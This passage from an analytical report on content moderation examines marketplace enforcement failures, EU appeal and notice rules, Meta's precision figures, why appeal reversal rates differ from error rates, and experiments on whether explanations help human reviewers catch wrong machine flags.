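Marketplaces also miss many of the products they ban. In early 2020, The Markup searched Amazon for 279 prohibited items related to weapons, crime and spying, and found at least one listing for 57 of them, including pill presses. Of the 97 listings it documented, at least 39 shipped from Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon itself was the seller for five.

In Britain, the consumer group Which? posed as a seller and listed a plug-in heater that looked identical to one the authorities had recalled in 2022. The group had tested eight such heaters, and all posed a risk of fire or electric shock. The table summarises Which?'s *How we were able to easily list illegal products for sale* (2024), including an update from January 2025.

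| Marketplace | First investigation, 2024 | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | Removed after seven weeks, when Which? reported it; relisted for two weeks | Removed within 24 hours |
| Amazon | Removed after two weeks; relisted for just over a week | Taken down after two weeks, apparently over its price; back on sale once Which? lowered the price |
| Etsy | On sale for over ten weeks in total | On sale for six weeks, until Which? reported it |
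| TikTok Shop | On sale for nearly three months | On sale for six weeks, until Which? reported it |

During the first investigation, Which? added the regulator's description of the heater and its electric shock warning to the eBay, Etsy and TikTok Shop listings, but all three stayed up. A text search could have found them, and matching photographs could have caught the follow-up listings, which the same seller accounts posted with the same image. Neither check requires lowering the threshold for flagging across the whole marketplace, so they needn't cause many more wrong flags. Blocking everything that looks like a recalled product would be riskier because, although it would catch unbranded heaters, it would also wrongly block the car seat with one different digit.

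These investigations don't show what share of banned listings gets through, because The Markup chose its items deliberately and Which? tested one product. But strict enforcement in one area doesn't mean thorough enforcement everywhere. In the same year eBay banned Labelle over a broken antique, it left a listing with an official hazard warning on sale until someone complained.

### Extra rules for business sellers in the EU

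The Digital Services Act gives sellers the same statement of reasons and complaint process as other users. Regulation 2019/1150, the platform-to-business regulation, also covers business sellers. Article 4 of that regulation requires a platform to give reasons when it restricts or suspends a business seller's listings, and at least 30 days' notice before it closes the account. The notice period gives the seller time to object before losing income. It doesn't apply if the platform can demonstrate repeated violations, so a system that counts one listing several times could wrongly deny a seller the notice.

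If the EU repeals the P2B Regulation, business sellers could lose the 30 days' notice, though they would keep their right to reasons under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission proposed the repeal in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law (see the accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document*, European Commission, 2025). Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest platforms, relies on definitions in the P2B Regulation, so legislators would have to renegotiate that act first. In late June 2026 the omnibus was still at the draft-report stage in the European Parliament, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

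## Error rates, appeals and outside audits

Complaints and individual cases show what can go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires judging a random sample of removals again. Meta does this itself and publishes the result, and outside researchers have tried similar checks on smaller platforms. Appeal figures are more common, especially in the EU, but are easily mistaken for error rates.

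### Meta's count of its own mistakes

Meta estimates that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. By that estimate, about one removal in 11 on Facebook and one in 12 on Instagram was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists the two averages among its main findings but does not give the number of wrong removals there.

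In the fourth quarter of 2025 the rate of mistakes held steady, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta didn't say how many posts the bug affected. (It names each set of reports after the half-year of publication, so the figures for early 2026 belong to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026).)

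The first such figures, for the third quarter of 2025, appeared in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, which Meta summed up as about one wrong removal in ten. It also announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That sounds like a far better record, but both figures can describe the same quarter. Suppose people publish 100,000 posts, Meta removes 1,000 of them, and 100 of those removals are wrong:

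wrong removals / all posts = 100 / 100,000 = 0.1%

wrong removals / all removals = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

The first figure is tiny mainly because Meta leaves more than 99% of posts alone.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reported that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, or about 570,000 a day across both platforms. These figures are second-hand, from the partisan news site The Post Millennial, but they fit Meta's percentages. At 90% precision on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, they would imply roughly 490 million removals, well under 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted.

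### How Meta labels the sample

Reviewers take a sample of removed items and label each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Meta then calculates a range meant to contain the true value 95 times out of 100, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. (An example on that page has "incorrectly" where Meta clearly means "correctly", which turns a 98% success rate into a 98% failure rate.)

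The range accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for labellers who misread a rule the same way the first reviewer did or lack the same context. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and that the measure covers most, but not all, of its enforcement. The measure also counts pieces of content, so it gives no error rate for disabled accounts.

Spam dominates any average over all removals because Meta removes hundreds of millions of pieces of it from Facebook each quarter, but fewer than 10 million items in some other categories. According to *False Positive Volume*, Meta therefore measures precision separately for narrower parts of the platform, combines each result with the number of removals there, and adds up the mistakes. If, in a hypothetical quarter, Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 5 million hate speech posts with 70% precision, overall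 precision would be 94.6%, even though three in ten hate speech removals were wrong.

Precision can also rise because a platform removes less. After Meta loosened its enforcement in January 2025, Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* objected that a company that takes down far less content will of course make fewer mistakes, and pointed to a 20% drop in Meta's proactive action against bullying. The objection holds for the number of mistakes, but it holds for precision only if the removals Meta gave up were the most doubtful ones, as they would be under a higher threshold for removal.

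Meta anticipated this concern, reporting that prevalence, its estimate of how common violating content is, had stayed level in most categories. Prevalence of bullying rose on Facebook, but Meta attributed this and other increases largely to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. That explanation may well be right, but if retraining reviewers can change measured prevalence, it can presumably change measured precision too, so a difference of a point or two between reports is weak evidence of a real change.

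### Test results for the newer systems

Meta published test results when it announced its wider use of AI in March 2026. The company claimed that the new systems found twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. It also claimed that they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

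Meta gave no sample sizes for these tests. Its "rate of mistakes" could mean the share of flags that were wrong or the share of permitted posts that the system flagged. A result for sexual solicitation is a poor guide to how the same systems handle slurs.

In one of Meta's examples, a system detected an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, which look harmless separately. When a hacked account such as Athenia Rodney's is banned, a warning about these signs would help whoever reviews the ban.

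Meta also promised that people would keep "a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. Like the EU's rule on supervising complaints, this promise leaves unclear whether a person must read each appeal.

### Successful appeals in the EU

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most of these appeals probably concerned the platforms' own rules, since 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced terms of service rather than the law.

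The largest platforms now report appeals on a standard template. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the first set of reports, which covers the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes had fully or partly reversed 39% of 45.3 million decisions, but the rates behind that average vary hugely.

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
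| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

This is a personal analysis of figures that the platforms reported themselves, and the platforms don't all define a complaint the same way. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how it decided any of them. Some complaints may also have come from people who wanted a post taken down, in which case a reversal wouldn't restore anything.

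The shopping services stand out. SHEIN's software may wrongly block many listings, its reviewers may accept almost any complaint, or sellers may complain mainly when they have proof. An invoice or a photo of a label can settle a dispute more easily than an argument about whether a post was a joke.

YouTube's low rate is just as hard to interpret. It also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms reported for repeatedly filing manifestly unfounded complaints. YouTube may receive a very large number of baseless appeals, or it may be reluctant to admit mistakes and quick to punish people who persist.

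### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate, but it is only a rough approximation because it depends on who appeals.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 100,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 10%. Of the wrongly affected users, 5% appeal, which makes 5,000 appeals. Of the 900,000 rightly affected users, 1% appeal, which makes another 9,000. The reviewers are perfect, so they reverse every wrong removal they see and nothing else:

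reversal rate = 5,000 / (5,000 + 9,000) ≈ 36%

The error rate is still 10%, and 95,000 mistakes stand because nobody appealed them.

The table keeps everything the same except how often rightly affected users appeal.

| Rightly affected users who appeal | Total appeals | Reversal rate | Error rate | Mistakes that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,900 | 85% | 10% | 95,000 |
| 1% | 14,000 | 36% | 10% | 95,000 |
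| 5% | 50,000 | 10% | 10% | 95,000 |

The two rates match only in the bottom row, where both groups are equally likely to appeal. A platform making the same mistakes could therefore look like Amazon or like YouTube, depending on how likely each group is to appeal.

Reviewers also make mistakes. A platform's reversal rate would be zero if it rejected every appeal and 100% if it approved every one, whatever the quality of the original decisions. A falling rate might mean that the software has improved, that reviewers have become stricter, or that people with good cases have stopped appealing.

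Meta could replace the invented percentages with real ones fairly easily. It already has a labelled sample of removals, so it could check how many of the wrong ones were appealed and how many of those appeals succeeded. It would have to count other corrections separately. According to the hateful conduct page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta also restores posts after finding its own mistakes, and it doesn't allow appeals where it sees extreme safety concerns.

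### Appeals Centre Europe and the missing content

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that settle disputes under Article 21 of the DSA. Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own policies, including any human rights exceptions. Between April 2025 and March 2026 they disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which they could review the content, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). The rate was 52% for removed content, 63% for content left up, and 35% for suspended accounts.

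In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. These cases made up 72% of all decisions, but they don't show that the platform was wrong, because nobody judged the post. Counting them as defeats would raise the platforms' overall loss rate from 59% to 88%. Maynard's analysis found that out-of-court bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of decisions in the second half of 2025, but defaults probably inflate that figure too.

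Most of the defaults involve account suspensions. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send the text of the user's profile instead. The 35% therefore comes from fewer than 150 cases across all platforms, and there is no reason to think they were typical. The centre also asks only for the last post that led to a suspension, so it could miss a mistake in an earlier strike.

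The centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so someone in Diego Urbina's or Athenia Rodney's position couldn't use it even if they lived in the EU.

For hate speech and restricted goods, the reviewed cases point in opposite directions:

| Policy | Removals the centre disagreed with | Decisions to leave content up that it disagreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 | 0 of 19 |
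| Hate speech | 35 of 77 | 1,006 of 1,433 |

On these figures, social media platforms are too quick to remove posts about restricted goods and too slow to remove hate speech.

But campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and they presumably picked clear examples. Nineteen cases are also too few to show that platforms rarely miss restricted goods.

Winning a case doesn't guarantee a remedy, and platforms often don't report whether they complied with the centre's decisions. Decisions took 65 days on average. In one successful case, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the picture was blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored it in March 2026.

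### Test messages on Twitch

Outsiders can test a filter by sending it messages and recording which ones it stops, although they can't draw a random sample of Meta's removals. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a program that streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch can switch on to hold back suspicious chat messages and show them to the channel's moderators. The team set up channels that nobody else could see and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets.

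At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages. It did worst on hatred expressed through stereotypes and insinuation, catching 6% or 7% of messages in the two collections that focus on it. The researchers then replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed. AutoMod caught all 110, so it seems to rely heavily on particular words.

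That reliance also causes mistaken flags. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when people clearly use them in an empowering way. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had the language model GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, some educational and some empowering. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

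Every sentence behind those percentages contained a phrase likely to cause trouble, so they aren't false positive rates for ordinary chat. Across the four collections, AutoMod flagged about 16% of harmless messages. The rate in everyday use is probably lower still, because one collection consists of messages written to fool classifiers.

The test covered only English text, and two of the four collections were synthetic. The bots sent isolated messages rather than conversations, although this may not have mattered much. When the team mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35 as before, apparently unaffected by the messages in between. The data are from December 2024 and January 2025, so Twitch may have improved the filter since. Because no real moderators took part, the study can't show how many wrong flags they would have undone.

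### Labelling delays on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, which lets researchers study real decisions instead of test messages. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed 10.6 million labels on posts from 2025. They used the delay between a post and its label to infer whether a person was involved, assuming that software acts within seconds and people take hours or days.

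The median delay in labeling was a few seconds for pornography, 8.4 days for rudeness and 13 days for intolerance. Bluesky confirms in its transparency report that people apply the rudeness and intolerance labels. But delay is only a rough guide to whether a person made the decision. Software working through a backlog could also produce a slow label, and a person who approves a machine's suggestion after two days may have added very little.

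Labels for sexual drawings and other figurative art had a median delay of almost 11 days, although Bluesky reported that people applied none of them in 2025. According to an earlier Bluesky report, moderators mostly used this label when users appealed because the software had mistaken their art for something else, so the delay seems to reflect people correcting the software.

To check accuracy, the researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves and considered 83.7% of them harmful. Agreement was 90% for the mostly automated labels and 76% for those that people applied, falling to 51% for rudeness. Nearly all the posts labelled rude were replies, and the researchers saw them without the rest of the conversation, which the moderators may have seen. Many of the apparent mistakes could therefore be the researchers' own, so the figures don't show that Bluesky's software is better than its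 moderators.

The mistakes that software probably made are easier to recognise. They included labels on film stills, pop album covers and body art that resembled self-harm. Bluesky also applied the self-harm label to posts with an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had shared to protest against the erasure of slavery from history. A moderator who recognised the photograph could correct that label in seconds.

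Bluesky missed far more posts than it wrongly labelled. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 22%. Majumdar and colleagues, an overlapping team, found a recall of 12% on their own sample, a difference of only about three posts.

Singh and colleagues also examined why both Bluesky's labels and a reconstruction of its published rules missed 36 harmful images. In 22 cases the classifier's score fell below the threshold, and in the other 14 Bluesky had no rule for what the classifier had detected. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 22 but none of the 14.

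### Two sets of official figures

EU law requires large platforms to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database and to publish summary reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, using 630 million database entries.

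The companies' reported counts should roughly match those in the database, and Facebook's do. Meta reported taking 172 million actions on Facebook on its own initiative under its terms of service, and the database contains 184 million. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database contains only 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, compared with 150,000 in the database.

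The database's information about automation is also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X made practically all those decisions on the day the content appeared. Anyone who used the database to calculate how often people review removals would get a badly wrong answer.

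The summary reports also include the platforms' own accuracy figures for their automated systems. Facebook reported precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.52, so by its own estimate its software misses almost half of all violations. Meta gives a lower precision for Facebook worldwide, 91%, but that figure also covers reviewers' decisions. YouTube reported recall of 0.0015 for users' content, so either its software catches almost no violations or YouTube calculated something other than recall.

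Trujillo and colleagues can show that two official accounts of moderation conflict, but they can't tell which is right. The database describes decisions but doesn't include the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether a removal was a mistake.

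## Experiments with people reviewing machine flags

Experiments with reviewers can show whether people undo wrong flags, which the test messages on Twitch cannot. Researchers give people posts that software has flagged, or plausibly could have, and vary what else appears on the screen. They then compare people's decisions with labels collected beforehand.

The main question is whether an aid, such as highlighted words or a written reason, helps a reviewer notice a wrong flag. So far, no aid has clearly helped people overturn wrong flags, and a fluent argument for the wrong verdict swayed some of them towards it. One aid made professional moderators slightly faster, and another made the work less upsetting for crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments.

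### Counting the flags a reviewer corrects

Suppose a moderator reviews 100 flags, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She overturns 12 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 8 of the right ones. She upholds the other 72 right flags, so she decides 72 + 12 = 84 cases correctly. Acting on every flag without review would have been correct in 80 cases, so her review raises accuracy from 80% to 84%.

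The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It takes two figures to measure:

wrong flags overturned = 12 / 20 = 60%

right flags upheld = 72 / 80 = 90%

The first figure matters most to users whose posts were wrongly flagged, eight of whom still lose their posts after human review. The second figure is needed because a moderator who overturned every flag would score 100% on the first.

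The table adds three other moderators who review the same 100 flags.

| Moderator | Wrong flags overturned (of 20) | Right flags overturned (of 80) | Agreement with the machine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the example | 12 | 8 | 80% | 84% |
| Reluctant to overturn | 4 | 0 | 96% | 84% |
| Quick to overturn | 20 | 16 | 64% | 84% |
| Upholds everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

The first three moderators are equally accurate, but they leave anywhere from 0 to 16 wrong flags in place. The last moderator corrects nothing and is only four points less accurate. She is probably also the fastest, since she doesn't need to read the posts. Agreement with the machine is no better a measure than accuracy, because a moderator who overturns 20 of the 100 flags agrees with it 80% of the time, whether she overturns the 20 wrong flags or 20 of the right ones.

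Calculating either figure requires a correct answer for every flag, which is hard to get for hate speech. Most of the experiments take their answers from research datasets, in which a few annotators decided what counted as hateful.

### Faster decisions at Snapchat

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on 25 experienced professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 text posts, 800 in each of three settings, and every post carried a notice that it had been reported as potentially harmful. In one setting, moderators saw the post without an explanation. In another, they also saw a generic explanation, the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, which marked the relevant words and their role. For example, it would tag "immigrants" in "immigrants are parasites" as the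 target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Generic explanations made no measurable difference, probably because experienced moderators already know the rules. In a survey afterwards, 12% said they had ignored the generic explanations and 80% said they had looked at them only when in doubt.

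Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations, while three became slower. Those three had all started with structured explanations, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts.

Most moderators (84%) preferred structured explanations to generic ones. But they said that when they were unsure in their regular work, the usual reasons were slang, unknown symbols and missing cultural context. Highlighting doesn't explain the slang or symbols, or provide the context. In the case of the woman's post about her own ethnic group, it would only point out a slur the moderator can already see.

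The researchers deliberately included some wrong explanations. In each setting, 80% of the posts broke the rules and had a correct explanation available, 10% broke the rules but had a wrong one, and 10% were permitted, so any explanation of the violation was wrong. One permitted post quoted an insult to women and answered it with "Shut up". The wrong explanation for this post did not mark that answer as a rejection of the insult.

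Calabrese and colleagues took the explanations from a human-annotated dataset because the best available model scored only about 53% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The 7.4% saving therefore shows what moderators could gain from a much better system than existed at the time. Newer language models may have closed some of the gap, but moderators might slow down or stop looking at the highlights if the highlights were wrong more often.

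### Explanations and wrong flags

Calabrese and colleagues found that the highlights saved moderators time without significantly changing their accuracy, either overall or on the permitted posts alone. Accuracy could have fallen if moderators had worked faster by trusting the highlights. With 25 moderators and 80 permitted posts per setting, the second comparison covers about 2,000 decisions in each, so a large drop would probably have been visible. The highlights also didn't help moderators correct more wrong flags.

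Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure here because 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who upheld every flag without reading the post would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the moderators scored between 73% and 92%. Some decisions counted as mistakes may have been correct, since crowd workers had labeled the posts and the moderators presumably knew the platform's policy better.

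In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 American crowd workers, about half of them Asian, to review 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate related to Covid-19. Half of the flags were wrong. The tweets were among those classified with the least confidence, the kind a platform would normally send to a person.

Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw the tweet with the words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted. A third group saw a counterfactual explanation, which was the tweet with a small edit that would change the classifier's verdict. In one tweet, for example, "chinese virus" became "corona virus". The researchers wrote the edited tweets themselves because software produced nonsense or changed the meaning too much.

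Participants judged 47.6% of the tweets correctly when the explanation highlighted words and 46.5% when it gave counterfactuals. Accepting every flag would have scored 50%. Nguyen and colleagues call the difference between the two formats statistically significant, but the published averages are about a tenth of a standard deviation apart, while the stated effect is about a third of a standard deviation. At least one of these figures must be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy from either format over no explanation.

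The accuracy figures also combine the six right flags with the six wrong ones, so a score of 47% could come from people who accepted nearly everything or from people who overturned right and wrong flags alike. Some of the low accuracy may reflect disagreement with the labels, which came from two undergraduates and relied on a definition that included hostility towards countries and organisations.

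Both formats made participants slower, in contrast to the Snapchat result. Crowd workers have to learn to read an unfamiliar explanation, and a counterfactual gives them a second tweet to read.

These results fit Tang and colleagues' small study of shopping videos, in which risk marks helped volunteers find violations but didn't help them reject a false alarm. An explanation of a flag mainly points to evidence for the flag. To overturn the flag, a reviewer often needs evidence the system didn't use, such as who wrote the post or what it was replying to.

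### Fluent reasons for the wrong verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested how far written explanations in favor of a verdict sway people. They asked GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so one of the two explanations always supported the wrong verdict. The researchers recruited 2,400 American crowd workers, and three people rated each tweet in each condition.

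The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The short explanations gave a direct answer to the question, while the longer ones gave step-by-step reasoning.

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short, for "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Short, for both verdicts | 3.14 | 3.97 |
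| Step by step, for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, for "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, for both verdicts | 3.13 | 4.11 |

If a system explains its own flags, it will generate an explanation of why a permitted tweet is hateful whenever it flags one by mistake. Short explanations of this kind raised ratings of permitted tweets by almost half a point, to 3.64, which is the most worrying result for wrong flags. Step-by-step explanations had little effect on the same tweets.

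Short reasons for "not hateful" didn't solve the problem either, because they lowered the ratings of hateful tweets (by 0.39) almost as much as those of permitted tweets (by 0.43). People moved towards the view they had read, whether or not it was right.

Without an explanation, three people gave ratings of 2, 2 and 4 to a tweet telling somebody to "ban the nazis" before worrying about the writer's tweets. Three other people rated it 4, 1 and 4 after seeing GPT-3's explanation that it downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology. The majority changed from "not hateful" to "hateful" because of an explanation that reverses the tweet's meaning, or perhaps just because different people rated it.

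That doubt also applies to the study's best-known result, that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. Wang and colleagues counted a tweet as misclassified if its majority label with an explanation differed from its majority label without one, regardless of which was correct. Each tweet had only three raters, and different ones each time, so some majorities would have changed by chance. The dataset's original annotators had also disagreed on half of the tweets. The average ratings are better evidence that explanations swayed people.

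Wang and colleagues recommend giving reasons for both verdicts, which left average ratings close to those without an explanation. This is a sensible safeguard if a platform shows written reasons anyway. But reviewers would have to read two arguments and would give roughly the same ratings as without them. Permitted tweets scored 3.14 with the short pair of explanations and 3.16 with no help.

The step-by-step pairs led to fewer changed labels than the short pairs, but they averaged 173 words. That takes more than half a minute to read, while Snapchat's moderators spent 18 seconds on the entire decision. Of the 300 crowd workers who received these pairs, 69 didn't scroll through the whole text.

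The researchers also had GPT-3 describe a tweet's context without arguing for either verdict. The average rating fell to 2.82 for permitted tweets and hardly changed for hateful ones, at 4.05, which is the pattern a useful aid should produce. However, a notable number of hateful tweets now got a majority for "not hateful", and many of the descriptions only summarised the tweet. Real background, such as the rest of the conversation, might work better than a model's guess at it.

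### Advice that people believe comes from AI

People may also trust a suggestion because they think a machine has checked it. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, studied this with disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They asked 50 people, nearly all of them experienced users of such platforms, to judge 70 disputes each and say whom they supported. Half of the participants worked alone. The others saw suggestions labelled as AI-generated, although the researchers had written them using earlier votes and comments by Dianping users. (Meituan, which owns Dianping, helped fund the study.)

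The researchers started from 100 real disputes and made versions that added or changed one detail, such as a reference to a platform rule, a threat, an offer of compensation or technical language. Among people working alone, five kinds of change increased support for the merchant, including padding that made a statement longer. Offers of compensation had one of the largest effects, raising the share who chose "support the merchant" by 15.5 percentage points.

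The suggestions weakened four of these biases. For example, in disputes with an added threat, support for the consumer was 12.1 points higher with the suggestions than among people working alone. But the suggestions strengthened the effect of references to rules, with support for the merchant 8.3 points higher.

They also introduced a bias in favour of statements with links, even though the links led nowhere. One participant found citations more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although no AI had verified anything. A moderator could make the same mistake when an AI summary repeats a rule quoted in a seller's appeal.

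Suggestions that criticised the opposing side shifted support towards consumers, but those that only gave reasons for their own side had no significant effect. Participants said the criticism exposed gaps in the argument, while the supporting reasons tended to repeat what they already thought.

Reducing a bias towards merchants doesn't necessarily make decisions more accurate, because a merchant who offers a refund or cites a real rule may have the better case. The suggestions also followed the earlier majority vote, so Li and colleagues didn't measure whether people would reject bad advice. The groups were small, and the paper prints the same test statistic for three comparisons, so its percentages are more reliable than its claims of statistical significance.

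The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the AI label, because nobody saw the same suggestions attributed to a person. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) used a design that can separate the two. People writing notes on posts received feedback from GPT-4, and about half were told that a human expert had written it.

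### Testing for automation bias

The most direct test of automation bias is to hide the machine's verdict until the reviewer has decided, then reveal it and let her revise her decision. Suppose she first judges 16 of 20 wrongly flagged posts to be permitted, then sees "hate speech, 0.83" on each post and changes her mind about four of the 16. She overturns 12 flags, as in the first example, but this test shows that the machine's verdict led to four of her eight mistakes. It would also show whether the verdict helped her recognise violations she had missed.

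None of the five main experiments works this way. Snapchat's moderators and the people reviewing anti-Asian tweets knew from the start that the posts were under suspicion, so the results can compare explanations of a flag but can't show the effect of the flag itself. Hiding the verdict properly would also mean mixing some unflagged posts into the queue, because moderators who know that every post was flagged can guess the verdict.

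Reviewers in the five experiments didn't see the classifier's confidence either. A score could help a moderator decide where to take more care, but only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 83% of the posts scored at 0.83 break the rule. For the car seat with one different digit, a score of 0.97 would be misleadingly high and might discourage her from checking the model number.

*ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on helping people catch labelling mistakes. Participants read 28 conversations between people and a language model, each with an existing label from one demographic group of annotators, and decided whether the final reply was toxic. Every participant worked under four conditions, including one with no AI hint and one with only a model's prediction. This design separates the effect of an informative hint from that of a prediction alone.

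### Protecting reviewers from hateful text

Some aids are meant to make the work less distressing. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to rate six negative emotions on five-point scales before and after the 12 tweets. The total rose by an average of 3.4 points without an explanation and 1.7 points with highlighted words. The researchers suggest that highlighting lets people glance at a few words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, it could also make wrong flags harder to spot, because the rest of the sentence may show that the author is quoting an insult to reject it.

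With counterfactuals, negative emotions rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and 1.7 points among the others. Asian participants also finished the 12 tweets faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a platform could save money by sending hateful posts to moderators from the group the posts attack, which would distress those moderators.

People who saw counterfactuals also came to agree slightly more with negative statements about China and South Korea than people who saw no explanation. Some of the edited tweets were still insulting, and participants may have thought these tweets were acceptable because the classifier no longer flagged them. Several of these differences are barely statistically significant, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the results need to be replicated.

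A platform can also change the text that reviewers see. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took this idea from earlier experiments on images, in which blurring and removing colour improved reviewers' mood without making them less accurate. Eighty people moderated 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original text with key words marked. A second saw the text with the target of the hate covered in grey, and a third saw offensive expressions replaced with milder words suggested by GPT-4o. The fourth group saw both changes but could click to see the original.

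In the table, emotional balance runs from −24 to 24, with higher scores meaning a better mood.

| Text shown | Emotional balance, before and after | Minutes taken | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Permitted comments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0, then 2.0 | 18 | 79% | 62% | 4% |
| Target hidden | 10.7, then 2.7 | 18 | 75% | 54% | 4% |
| Milder words | 10.4, then 0.2 | 26 | 80% | 67% | 7% |
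| Both changes, original on request | 10.4, then −0.3 | 25 | 79% | 71% | 13% |

Everyone's mood got much worse, and the groups didn't differ significantly in mood or fatigue afterwards. But participants who saw altered text rated the hateful comments as less severe, and 75% of those asked about the milder wording said it had protected their well-being. Perhaps the altered text did help, but the extra seven or eight minutes with the comments cancelled out the benefit. A session of under half an hour may also be too short to show an effect that would matter to someone who moderates comments all day.

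Park and colleagues conclude that the changes did not reduce accuracy, and they point to the larger share of hateful comments deleted. The last column suggests a cost. They don't report it, but it follows from their averages because exactly half the comments were permitted:

permitted comments deleted = 1 + hateful comments deleted − 2 × accuracy

For the last group this is 1 + 0.71 − 1.58 = 0.13, or six to seven of the 50 permitted comments, compared with two in the group that saw the original text. The calculation uses rounded averages, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in hateful comments deleted, so the gap could be chance. But it also has a plausible explanation, since one participant who saw only the milder wording said she often deleted a comment after imagining the worst version of it.

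Altered text would be particularly unhelpful for the woman who uses a slur about herself. Hiding the target would conceal that she is talking about her own group, and milder wording would remove the disputed word. A reviewer could click to see the target and the original wording, but one participant who wanted to avoid the stress looked at original expressions only twice in the session.

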